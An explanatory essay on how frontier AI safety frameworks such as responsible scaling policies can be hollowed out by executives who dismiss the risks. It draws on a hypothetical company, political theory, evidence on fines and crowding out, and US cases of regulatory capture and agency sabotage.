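# Designing frontier safety frameworks that survive administration by people who dismiss the risks

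## What the frameworks are and how a dismissive leader could defeat them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe dangers and respond to the results. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says these policies suit harms that would be severe, sudden or irreversible, that have a credible path to happening, and that the model makes more likely than a search engine already does. Most other problems with AI products fall under a company's ordinary risk policies.

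### What a framework contains

Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale hacking, and models that act autonomously, especially by automating AI research. A few cover additional risks, such as Google DeepMind's, which adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere's instead focuses on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

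For each danger, the company usually sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

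Evaluations test where a model stands against a threshold, but they are always approximations. Nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment, which would be to give amateurs a model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the substitutes: laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and, most commonly, sets of questions easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier questions probably cannot do the real task, but this inference holds only if the testers tried seriously to get its best performance, which takes skilled people and time. Some companies also leave a buffer by applying safeguards when a model nears the threshold.

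The safeguards are of two kinds. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Deployment measures, such as monitoring and filters, stop users from getting dangerous help from a model the company runs. If neither is ready in time, many frameworks provide for a halt.

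Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reports that it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

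Lastly, companies say how they will report on their compliance and how they will amend the text. They amend it often; METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, from 1.0 to 3.4.

The counts below come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the end of 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

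| Element | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

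All twelve companies kept the ability to change their policies. Five made no commitment to test their models' full capabilities, and without such testing a company may never detect that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The if-then form

The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The developer also delays release or further development until that protection is in place.

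OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation brought stronger safeguards.

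### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 and described it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the policy's most notable feature was perhaps a commitment to pause the scaling of its models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment. OpenAI published a trial version of its own policy before the end of 2023.

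Governments then brought a practice of a few companies closer to a norm. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each signatory to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. They also promise to assign sufficient resources to the work and to explain publicly any change of approach. The commitments are voluntary and specify no penalty.

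By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had none. The law now also requires large developers in California to publish a framework, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) notes.

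### The design problem

METR meant these policies to appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who fears catastrophe can support a promise to stop when tests show dangerous abilities, and so can someone who thinks it too early to worry and expects the tests to find none. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that people don't have to agree that the risks are imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain measures if they arose.

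This is a good argument for adopting a framework but a much weaker account of what happens afterwards. The if-then form replaces a dispute about the future with a question of measurement, and METR made its argument conditional on the evaluations being sufficiently accurate. In practice, the company's management hires the people who measure, pays for the tests and interprets the results. The scheme can work with a sceptic who agrees to be bound by honest tests, but it is at risk if that sceptic also runs the tests and considers them a waste of money.

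Larkfield is a hypothetical company whose framework borrows from those of real developers. It tests whether each major model can help with biological weapons. If a model gives a novice meaningful help, Larkfield will not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A safety advisory group makes recommendations about release, the chief executive decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Larkfield publishes a report on every model and may revise the framework as long as it explains why. The founder, who signed the framework and took it seriously, retires in January. The board appoints a chief executive who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is a fantasy but sees no point in a public row over scrapping the framework.

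Appointments change first. When the head of the advisory group leaves in February, the chief executive replaces them with a capable product manager who also considers the risks overblown. The framework has no rule about who may sit on the group.

In April a new model does well on the biology questions, though not conclusively. The founder would have switched on heightened safeguards at that point. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several real developers that did so in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Larkfield's new advisory group instead requires proof that the model has crossed it. The threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice, a term vague enough to support either decision. The group concludes that nobody has shown such help, so the model is below the threshold and Larkfield releases it with ordinary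 protections.

Larkfield then cuts spending on testing. In July it drops trials with human novices, which are slow and expensive, and keeps the question sets. Two researchers who were skilled at drawing out a model's full capabilities resign, and the chief executive leaves their posts empty. The next model therefore scores lower than it would have under a serious effort, and the low score becomes a reason to spend even less. Cutting user monitoring is more tempting still. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. An executive who believes the monitoring guards against nothing would see that as a large expense with no benefit.

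The reports are the last thing to deteriorate. Larkfield published its April report on the day it released the model. Its report on the October model appears six weeks late, is half as long, and omits the test details as commercially sensitive. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information on that ground, within limits.

By December Larkfield has released two models that the founder would have held back, without changing the framework on its website. It is hard to point to a lie, because each decision resembles ordinary management. One or two may have been sensible, since question sets are cheaper and reading a threshold too cautiously has drawbacks.

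### Three ways the year could end

Suppose that the April model was in fact dangerous. What the framework was worth depends on what happened between the test and the release.

It **binds** if it makes the chief executive act against their own preference. Larkfield's chief executive may still want to release the model in April, but the company releases it in July with proper safeguards, because someone else had the power to delay it or because the consequences of an April release would have been too severe.

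It **fails visibly** if Larkfield releases the model anyway and people outside management can detect the breach soon afterwards, or if Larkfield announces that it is abandoning the commitment. This is a poor result because the model is out either way, but directors, employees, customers and governments learn that the promise no longer holds while they still have time to respond.

The framework **fails silently** if it stays in force on paper while Larkfield stops doing the required work or does it only as a formality, as in the year just described. This is arguably worse than having no framework, because other people keep relying on the document.

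Breaches of some Seoul commitments are easier to see than breaches of others. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Anyone could check whether they had, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The promise to assign "sufficient resources" has no deadline or required product, so a company could give its safety team too little for a year without outsiders being able to show a breach. But public exposure was not enough to make every late company comply. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to produce a full framework.

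Silent failure would probably be easy at present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on its criteria, three times the current median. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as "not clear", and its more favourable entry for Anthropic rested on the company's own survey response. Bengio and colleagues add that no standardised external audits exist. This does not show that any of these companies is failing to do the work, but an outsider would have trouble telling Larkfield under the founder from Larkfield under the successor. As soon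 as the companies had signed, the commentary *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* warned that such policies probably need "the right spirit" and that people might not notice if a company wrote a basically meaningless one.

### Why plan for such a leader

A framework has no expiry date, so it may outlast the chief executive who adopted it. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, which showed how quickly control of a leading developer can come into question. A sale can put a company under an owner who never endorsed its framework. A stock market listing brings in shareholders who may see a delayed model mainly as lost revenue.

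Beliefs about the risks also change without anyone leaving. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 safety was a leading concern for many policymakers and developers, and that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models. It then describes a dramatic political shift, with the US federal government actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Some leaders are already sceptics. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leadership of Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, consistently downplays frontier risk and at times dismisses it.

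Competition is another source of pressure on the frameworks. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited what competitors might do. This is not evidence that their leaders dismiss the risks, because a leader who thinks the danger is real can still conclude that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

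The difference matters to a designer because the two kinds of leader damage different parts of a framework. A leader who believes in the risks but yields to competition still wants to know what the model can do. That leader has reason to keep the evaluations honest, to press for rules that slow every company at once, and to give way mainly when a bad result should stop a release. A dismissive leader has no use for the results and cuts the testing itself.

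METR's 2023 proposal includes an exception that can constrain a leader who believes in the risks but not one who dismisses them. In some scenarios, METR would let a developer under pressure from rivals continue scaling after exhausting other ways to reduce the danger. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. A leader who believed in the risks might admit this, and the failure would at least be visible. Larkfield's chief executive would never invoke the exception, because they don't believe the scaling is unsafe.

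The line between leaders who dismiss the risks and leaders who accept them can blur. An executive who thinks the risks are real but finds the delay unacceptable has a strong motive to decide that the risks are small after all. Here, "dismissive leader" therefore means anyone with authority over a framework who believes that the risks it addresses are negligible, whether sincerely or because the belief is convenient.

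## Choosing what kind of leader to design for

The drafters of a framework can't know who will administer it in five years, but they have to assume something about that person. A rule that suits a conscientious chief executive may not constrain one who dismisses the risks, while a stricter rule may obstruct or insult the conscientious one. Political theorists have argued for nearly three centuries about what kind of person to design rules for, mostly with kings, parliaments and taxpayers in mind. They usually assume that person is selfish, but a leader can dismiss the risks without being selfish, so their advice needs some adjustment before a company can use it.

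### The case for assuming the worst

The Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) gives the classic advice, which is to design a government as if every man were a knave who pursues only his private interest. Otherwise, citizens have no protection except the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume counted as no protection at all.

Hume did not think people were really like that. He called the maxim true in politics but false in fact, because people behave differently in groups. Honour restrains most individuals, but it weakens when they act as a party, because a man can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves the common cause and soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints. His explanation fits an AI company rather well. Suppose that everyone senior at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose new chief executive hollowed out its framework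 within a year, considers the risks overblown. An executive there could drop a test without being greedy and without losing the respect of anyone they care about.

Hume also argued that a power held by a single person may be too great in one person's hands and too small in another's, because kings and ministers differ in ambition, ability and popularity. The discretion in Larkfield's framework was safe with the founder but became dangerous when the successor took over.

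James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), described how to arrange offices so that they restrain one another. Each branch of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other branches and should not depend on them for pay. Officials also need the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to do so, which they have when defending the powers of their office also protects their own position. Larkfield's safety advisory group has none of these safeguards, since the chief executive controls its members' posts and pay.

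Madison made an exception for judges. Because they need special qualifications, he would let other branches choose them and rely on permanent tenure to end their dependence on whoever chose them. A company that needs technical experts on its safety committee could do something similar. Madison was also wary of giving an official an absolute veto, because the holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

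### The worst-case argument in numbers

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985) gave Hume's maxim a more exact defence in *The Reason of Rules*. Their chapter "Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis" begins with someone who hires a builder. The customer checks the builder's reputation and would not hire a likely cheat, but still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there in case the builder turns out to be one. Drafting it this way implies no opinion of the actual builder.

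That leaves open how much protection is worth having, since strict rules also stop well-meaning people from doing useful things. Brennan and Buchanan answer that bad behaviour does disproportionate harm. They imagine that half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the lower price that competition would produce. An economist who assumes they all charge the price halfway between will underestimate the damage, because the loss to society rises with the square of the shortfall in output.

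The same reasoning applies to a framework that calls for ten safety tests before every release. Suppose the harm from skipping tests, in arbitrary units, equals the square of the number skipped, and that half of the company's future leaders will run all ten tests and half will run none.

1. The average leader skips five tests. A drafter who plans for that leader expects a harm of 5 × 5 = 25.
2. In fact no leader skips five. Half do no harm and half do 10 × 10 = 100, so the expected harm is 50.
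3. A leader who did a harm of exactly 50 would skip about seven tests. That is the single leader to plan for, and they are worse than the average but better than the worst.

Suppose a strict rule would guarantee all ten tests but cause 30 units of harm by delaying harmless models. The drafter who planned for the average leader would wrongly reject the rule, judging that it did more harm than good. But a drafter who took the worst leader as certain would accept up to 100 units of harm for protection worth 50. The argument supports leaning towards the worst case, a weaker conclusion than Hume's maxim.

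Whether the strict rule is worth having also depends on how likely a dismissive leader is, so a drafter has to estimate that likelihood. If only one future leader in ten is dismissive, the average leader skips one test and does a harm of 1, while the expected harm is 10. Designing for the average leader then understates the expected harm tenfold, but the strict rule at 30 is no longer worth having.

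This argument assumes that harm is convex, meaning that each further step towards bad behaviour does more harm than the one before. If every skipped test did equal harm, designing for the average leader would be enough. If the first few did most of the harm, the argument would support the opposite conclusion. Brennan and Buchanan derive convexity from ordinary demand curves, and it may not hold for safety testing. It probably holds where tests overlap, because skipping one matters little while others cover the same danger. It probably fails where every test depends on the same few people who are skilled at eliciting a model's capabilities, because once they leave, all the results are unreliable and further cuts do little extra harm. In that case a mildly careless leader does nearly as much damage as a contemptuous one, and the drafter has to guard against both.

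Brennan and Buchanan add a reason to expect more bad leaders than random selection would produce. If a government auctioned off a monopoly, the highest bidders would include the people who meant to exploit it most, and they expect political office to attract people in a similar way. The top job at an AI company might also attract people who dismiss the risks, because they see fewer drawbacks in it than people who fear causing a catastrophe.

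Brennan later thought that the two of them had gone too far, and in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (2000) he called the knave assumption "unduly restrictive". He pointed to laboratory experiments in which between a third and a half of subjects cooperate even though they would earn more by being selfish. He preferred Alexander Hamilton's remark that mankind has a "portion of honour" that can be built on, though Hamilton had elsewhere borrowed the knave maxim from Hume.

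### What strict rules do to willing people

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes deviant-centred rules from complier-centred ones. A deviant-centred rule carries rewards or punishments large enough to sway even the most selfish person it covers. A complier-centred rule assumes that people are generally willing to cooperate but can be corrupted. *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design* (Tena-Sánchez, 2011) lists ways in which deviant-centred rules can backfire. A heavy penalty may lead people to consider an offence that had never occurred to them. Employees threatened with punishment for lateness become demoralised and learn when it will go unnoticed. Tough sanctions suggest that other people are cheating, and they can deter conscientious people from taking the job.

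Pettit would therefore start with screening, as courts do when they let the parties reject jurors who have a stake in the outcome. He would then use mild sanctions that do not treat people as suspects, and reserve severe ones for repeat offenders. He borrows the idea of escalation from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. In their "enforcement pyramid" for companies, the regulator starts with persuasion and exhausts each level before moving to the next, up to revoking a licence. This is sensible for offences that are frequent, detectable and survivable, but much less reassuring when a chief executive's first serious offence might be releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

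The economist Bruno Frey put the objection most directly in the title of his 2002 paper, *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*. "Crowding out" means that outside pressure displaces a person's own motivation to do something. According to *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001), this happens when people feel that a rule controls them or that nobody acknowledges their good intentions. A rule that people experience as supportive can strengthen their motivation instead.

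If Frey is right, the calculation with the ten tests is incomplete, because it assumes that a new rule doesn't change how good leaders behave. Suppose a weaker rule means the dismissive leader can get away with skipping only eight tests instead of ten, but it also offends the willing leaders, who begin to treat it as a formality and skip six. The harm is then 64 under the dismissive half and 36 under the willing half. The average is 50, the same as before the rule, and the company has also paid for the rule.

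Frey and colleagues support the theory with tax records from the 26 Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the national average, after adjusting for tax rates, audits and other factors. In purely representative cantons it was about four points above. The gap is large, but constitutions were not assigned at random, and cantons with public-spirited citizens may have chosen more participation. The comparison is also better evidence about letting people take part in decisions than about strict penalties.

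A better test of penalties comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pickups at ten private centres over twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

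| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled the lateness it was meant to reduce, and removing it did not help. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse and begun to see it as a service with a price. Or they may have learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, when before they had wondered whether repeated lateness would lead to something serious, such as the exclusion of their child. The second explanation does not require parents to have become less conscientious, and it is more worrying for a framework because a dismissive chief executive could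 learn from a small published penalty exactly how little a breach would cost.

Later work narrows the lesson. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design with records for each family. Lateness rose again, and it rose most among families who had often been late already, which is a little hard to square with the idea that fines corrupt conscientious parents. But in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups at 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced fines. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the burden on staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and persistent offenders risked exclusion. Because the town introduced all of this together, nobody can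 tell which part reduced the lateness.

Bohnet, Frey and Huck found in a model and a laboratory experiment that people honour contracts when enforcement is weak or strong, but not when it is moderate. A survey that Frey co-wrote concludes that crowding out is real but outweighs the ordinary effect of incentives only in specific cases. None of the subjects was an executive deciding whether to release a product worth billions, so the results transfer loosely at best. They do suggest avoiding rules that are harsh enough to offend but too weak to deter.

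They also suggest asking whose goodwill is at stake. A dismissive leader has little goodwill towards safety testing to lose, but the researchers who run the tests have a great deal, and the company could lose much of it if a rule treats them as suspects.

### The knave and the sincere disbeliever

Hume's knave understands what a rule is for and evades it for gain, whereas a dismissive leader may be honest and think the rule pointless. A simple game that Brennan uses to analyse trust helps show why this difference matters. One player decides whether to trust another. If the second player honours the trust, each gets 2. If the second player exploits it, they get 3 and the first player loses 1. A purely selfish second player would exploit the trust, so the first player refuses to give it and both get nothing. Brennan then gives the second player a conscience. If the shame of exploiting the trust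 outweighs the extra 1 they would gain, the second player does better by honouring it.

But shame requires a sense of having wronged someone. Larkfield's successor inherited the framework, so they may feel they promised nothing, and they believe a skipped test endangers nobody. Even a conscientious successor could therefore skip tests without feeling ashamed.

In some ways the sincere disbeliever is easier to restrain than the knave. Honest people often obey clear rules that they consider silly, and a chief executive who sees no point in a safety report may well publish it on time because the company said it would. Screening may also work better on sincere disbelievers, but only if the board wants to keep them out. Brennan notes that selfish candidates have every reason to pose as public-spirited, whereas a sincere sceptic may tell the board what they think.

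In other ways the disbeliever is worse than a knave who knows the danger, because the knave has a selfish reason to avoid disaster. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the company $10 billion in damages. A knave who puts the chance at one in a hundred faces an expected cost of $100 million, and may pay for safeguards for that reason alone. A disbeliever who puts it at one in a million sees an expected cost of $10,000, and raising the damages tenfold would bring that to only $100,000. A penalty for skipping the test itself can deter even a leader who doesn't believe in the catastrophe, as long as they expect to be penalized.

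A veto held by someone else also works with both kinds of leader, because the decision no longer depends on their opinion of the risk. It works only if the holder has the independence that Madison described and does not come to share the company's view. Regulatory capture, in which an enforcing body comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, would make the veto ineffective.

Standards and duties to consider, however, do little to constrain the disbeliever. Larkfield's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and someone who thinks the risk is zero will conclude that having no safeguards meets that standard. If the framework requires leaders to consider the danger before each release, the disbeliever can think about it for ten minutes and write a memo concluding in good faith that there is nothing to worry about. The knave can write the same memo, and a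 reader could not tell which of them had written it.

| Provision | Knave | Sincere disbeliever |
|---|---|---|
| Veto held by an independent person or body | Restrains | Restrains |
| Penalty for a missed test or report | Deters if large and likely enough | Deters if large and likely enough |
| Damages after a catastrophe | Deter to some extent | Hardly deter |
| Clear duty with a deadline but no penalty | Evades it when nobody is checking | Often does the minimum |
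| Standard such as "adequate safeguards" | Pretends to have met it | Believes they have met it |
| Duty to consider the risk | Goes through the motions | Considers the risk and dismisses it |

Outsiders will rarely know which kind of leader a company has, and leaders whose scepticism is convenient may not know which kind they are. A framework is safer if its most important provisions work whichever kind is in charge, and only the first two provisions in the table do.

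### Dividing the framework between them

A company can choose what kind of leader to assume for each provision separately. The drafter can imagine that the person in charge does the least that the wording allows. If the result could be a dangerous release that nobody can undo, the drafter should write that provision for the worst leader. This applies to provisions on the final decision to release over an objection, whether tests take place at all, who appoints and removes the testers, whether the results reach anyone outside management, and how the framework can change. A founder who takes the risks seriously also has reason to accept these limits, because their own beliefs may soften under commercial pressure.

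These provisions should be few, since each one has drawbacks even under good leaders. They should also be strong, because the evidence weighs against moderate enforcement. They should apply to the chief executive and the board, who can do the most harm, and restrict researchers as little as possible.

Willing staff should decide how to draw out a model's abilities, which new dangers to look for, and how to interpret ambiguous results. No drafter can specify these decisions in advance, and a detailed checklist would encourage people to do only what it lists. For this work, the advice to design for people who want to comply seems right. Researchers should help write the procedures, know the reasons for them, and be free to replace a test when they find a better one.

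The two halves depend on each other. Giving discretion to willing staff achieves nothing if a dismissive leader can choose the staff, as Larkfield's could. Under a divided framework, Larkfield's head of testing could still drop the trials with human novices in favour of a better method, but the chief executive could neither order that change to save money nor replace the head of testing for refusing. Skilled researchers might still resign, and although a strict rule can force Larkfield to fill their posts by a certain date, it can't make the replacements care about the work.

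## How hostile or captured officials have disabled rules in government

Governments have often put rules in the hands of people who opposed them. Scholars describe two main ways an agency turns against its purpose: regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency that regulates it, and sabotage, in which the agency's own leaders set out to disable it. A chief executive who dismisses the risks is more like a saboteur, but capture still matters to framework designers because the independent people meant to restrain that executive can be captured.

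### How capture works

The best-known account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. They can do this because they are better organised than the public, an idea that ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule costs 10 million consumers $2 a year each and earns five companies $4 million each. Each company can afford a lobbyist to defend the rule, but no consumer will spend a day fighting it to save $2.

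Safety testing has a similar imbalance. It protects many people, most of whom are unaware of it, while a delayed release hurts a few product teams who know exactly what they are losing.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) showed how hidden information makes capture possible. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a company's true costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that the company is more efficient than it admits, and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge evidence but can hide it, and the legislature can't tell whether it has done so. Suppose hiding the proof is worth $10 million to the company, and a favour such as a promised job is worth half as much to the official as it costs the company. The company can then offer the official a favour worth up to $5 million to them. To prevent this, the legislature must either pay the agency at least that much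 for producing the evidence or change the company's terms so that the company gains less when the evidence is hidden.

A board that reads "no dangerous abilities found" in a test report is in the legislature's position, because it can't tell whether the testers found nothing or found something and hid it. The model suggests that testers should gain from reporting bad news, or at least lose nothing by it.

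Capture can also happen without any bargain. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) argued that regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them or share their social circles. He called this cultural capture and applied the idea to financial regulators in the years before 2008. Rules on conflicts of interest do little to prevent it, since no money changes hands. An AI company's safety committee could be captured in this way if its members spend most of their time with colleagues who think the safety tests are excessive.

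Capture is easy to allege, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter asks anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest in a way others could dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it and that the industry acted to cause the shift. A decision that pleases the industry is not enough evidence, because the industry may have been right. Likewise, a safety committee's approval of a release that management wanted does not by itself show that the committee was captured.

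The evidence supports a weaker claim than Stigler's. His earlier work with Claire Friedland found no sign that electricity regulation lowered consumer prices (ProMarket, 2022), but a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses in his 1971 article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, in which rules on drug testing or bank safety can do good on balance and still favour large firms that can afford to comply. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review found mixed evidence on whether officials favour an industry they come from or hope to join. Capture therefore looks like a common pressure that varies in strength, and independent overseers are worth having even though some will give in to it.

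### When the leaders oppose the mission

The legal scholar David Noll studied the closer analogy in *Administrative Sabotage*. He defines sabotage as an agency's deliberate attempt to kill or nullify all or part of a program that Congress charged it with running. Killing a program removes its legal force, while nullifying it leaves the law in place without practical effect, so the program fails silently.

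Noll uses a tax example to distinguish sabotage from idleness. If Congress orders 10,000 audits of rich taxpayers and the tax service does none, the service is idle, and a new head can resume the work next year. If the service also fires everyone able to do the audits, that is sabotage, because a new head has to rebuild the staff first. The chief executive of Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, did a milder version of this by leaving the posts of two skilled testers empty.

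Noll's definition depends on intent, so it does not fully fit someone who sincerely dismisses the risks. Larkfield's chief executive may not have meant to destroy the framework, but the trials with human novices still stopped. Designers are therefore better off checking for lost capacity than for bad motives.

Courts also have trouble judging motive, because officials can easily invent a technical reason for a destructive decision and judges are reluctant to probe the thinking of another branch of government. Noll found no case in which a federal court had held that a president or agency violated the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully by administering a law in bad faith. Judges are more willing to enforce a specific duty that leaves the official no discretion.

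In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) define the title term as the systematic undermining of an agency's ability to carry out its legal mandate. They argue that critics who portray agencies as all-powerful overlook how vulnerable agencies are to a hostile president.

Opponents of a program have seven main ways to disable it, and each has a counterpart inside an AI company.

| Move | Case in US government | Equivalent in an AI company |
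|---|---|---|
| Leave posts empty | The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 | The safety advisory group has too few members to meet |
| Cut or refuse money | In 2017 the health department cut advertising for Affordable Care Act insurance from $100 million to $10 million | Testers get too little computing power for full evaluations |
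| Drive out experts | In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved two research offices from Washington to Kansas City, and many staff left | Management reassigns the testers to product work |
| Reinterpret | In 2017 the Interior Department decided that a 1918 bird protection law did not cover unintentional killing | "Meaningful" help to a novice comes to require conclusive proof |
| Delay | In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed a rule on chemical accidents by 20 months | The company releases a model now and promises safeguards later |
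| Stop collecting data | In 2017 the EPA withdrew its request for methane data from oil and gas companies | The company stops recording attempts at misuse |
| Repeal | In 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health | A new version of the framework omits a danger |

Courts later threw out both the new reading of the bird law and the delay to the chemical rule. Judges could compare these written decisions with the statutes, but they have much less to examine when a post is empty. Staff losses are also harder to reverse. Noll quotes a congressional committee that called the two relocated agriculture offices "shells of their former selves" and expected the lost knowledge to take years to recover.

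Repeal is the most visible of these moves and often the most difficult. Noll argues that presidents turn to sabotage largely because Congress so rarely repeals a program. Similarly, if a framework is very hard to amend, a dismissive leader may undermine the work it requires instead of changing the text. The framework therefore needs to protect the staff, money and data for that work as well as its own wording.

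### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce eighteen consumer finance laws, and tried to shield it from political opponents. A single director served a five-year term, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than from Congress's annual budget. Its director could request up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Within five years, according to figures Noll cites, the bureau was returning an average of $43 million a week to consumers.

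The first director, Richard Cordray, resigned in late 2017. His five-year term had protected him in office, but that protection did not cover the vacancy he left. President Trump used a general law on vacant posts to install Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director, who had once sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau. In January 2018 Mulvaney requested no money from the Federal Reserve and ran the bureau on $177 million of reserves. He assigned political appointees to shadow senior staff protected by civil service law, and stayed, delayed or rescinded major rules, including one on payday loans. The bureau also supported a lawsuit challenging its own structure.

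That lawsuit, *Seila Law v. CFPB*, reached the Supreme Court, which ruled 5–4 in June 2020 that Congress could not protect a lone director of this kind from removal by the president. The Court struck down the protection but left the rest of the bureau intact. Seven months later, President Biden used the ruling to force out Kathleen Kraninger, a Trump appointee whose term would otherwise have run until December 2023. Protection from removal also covers officials who oppose the purpose of their post.

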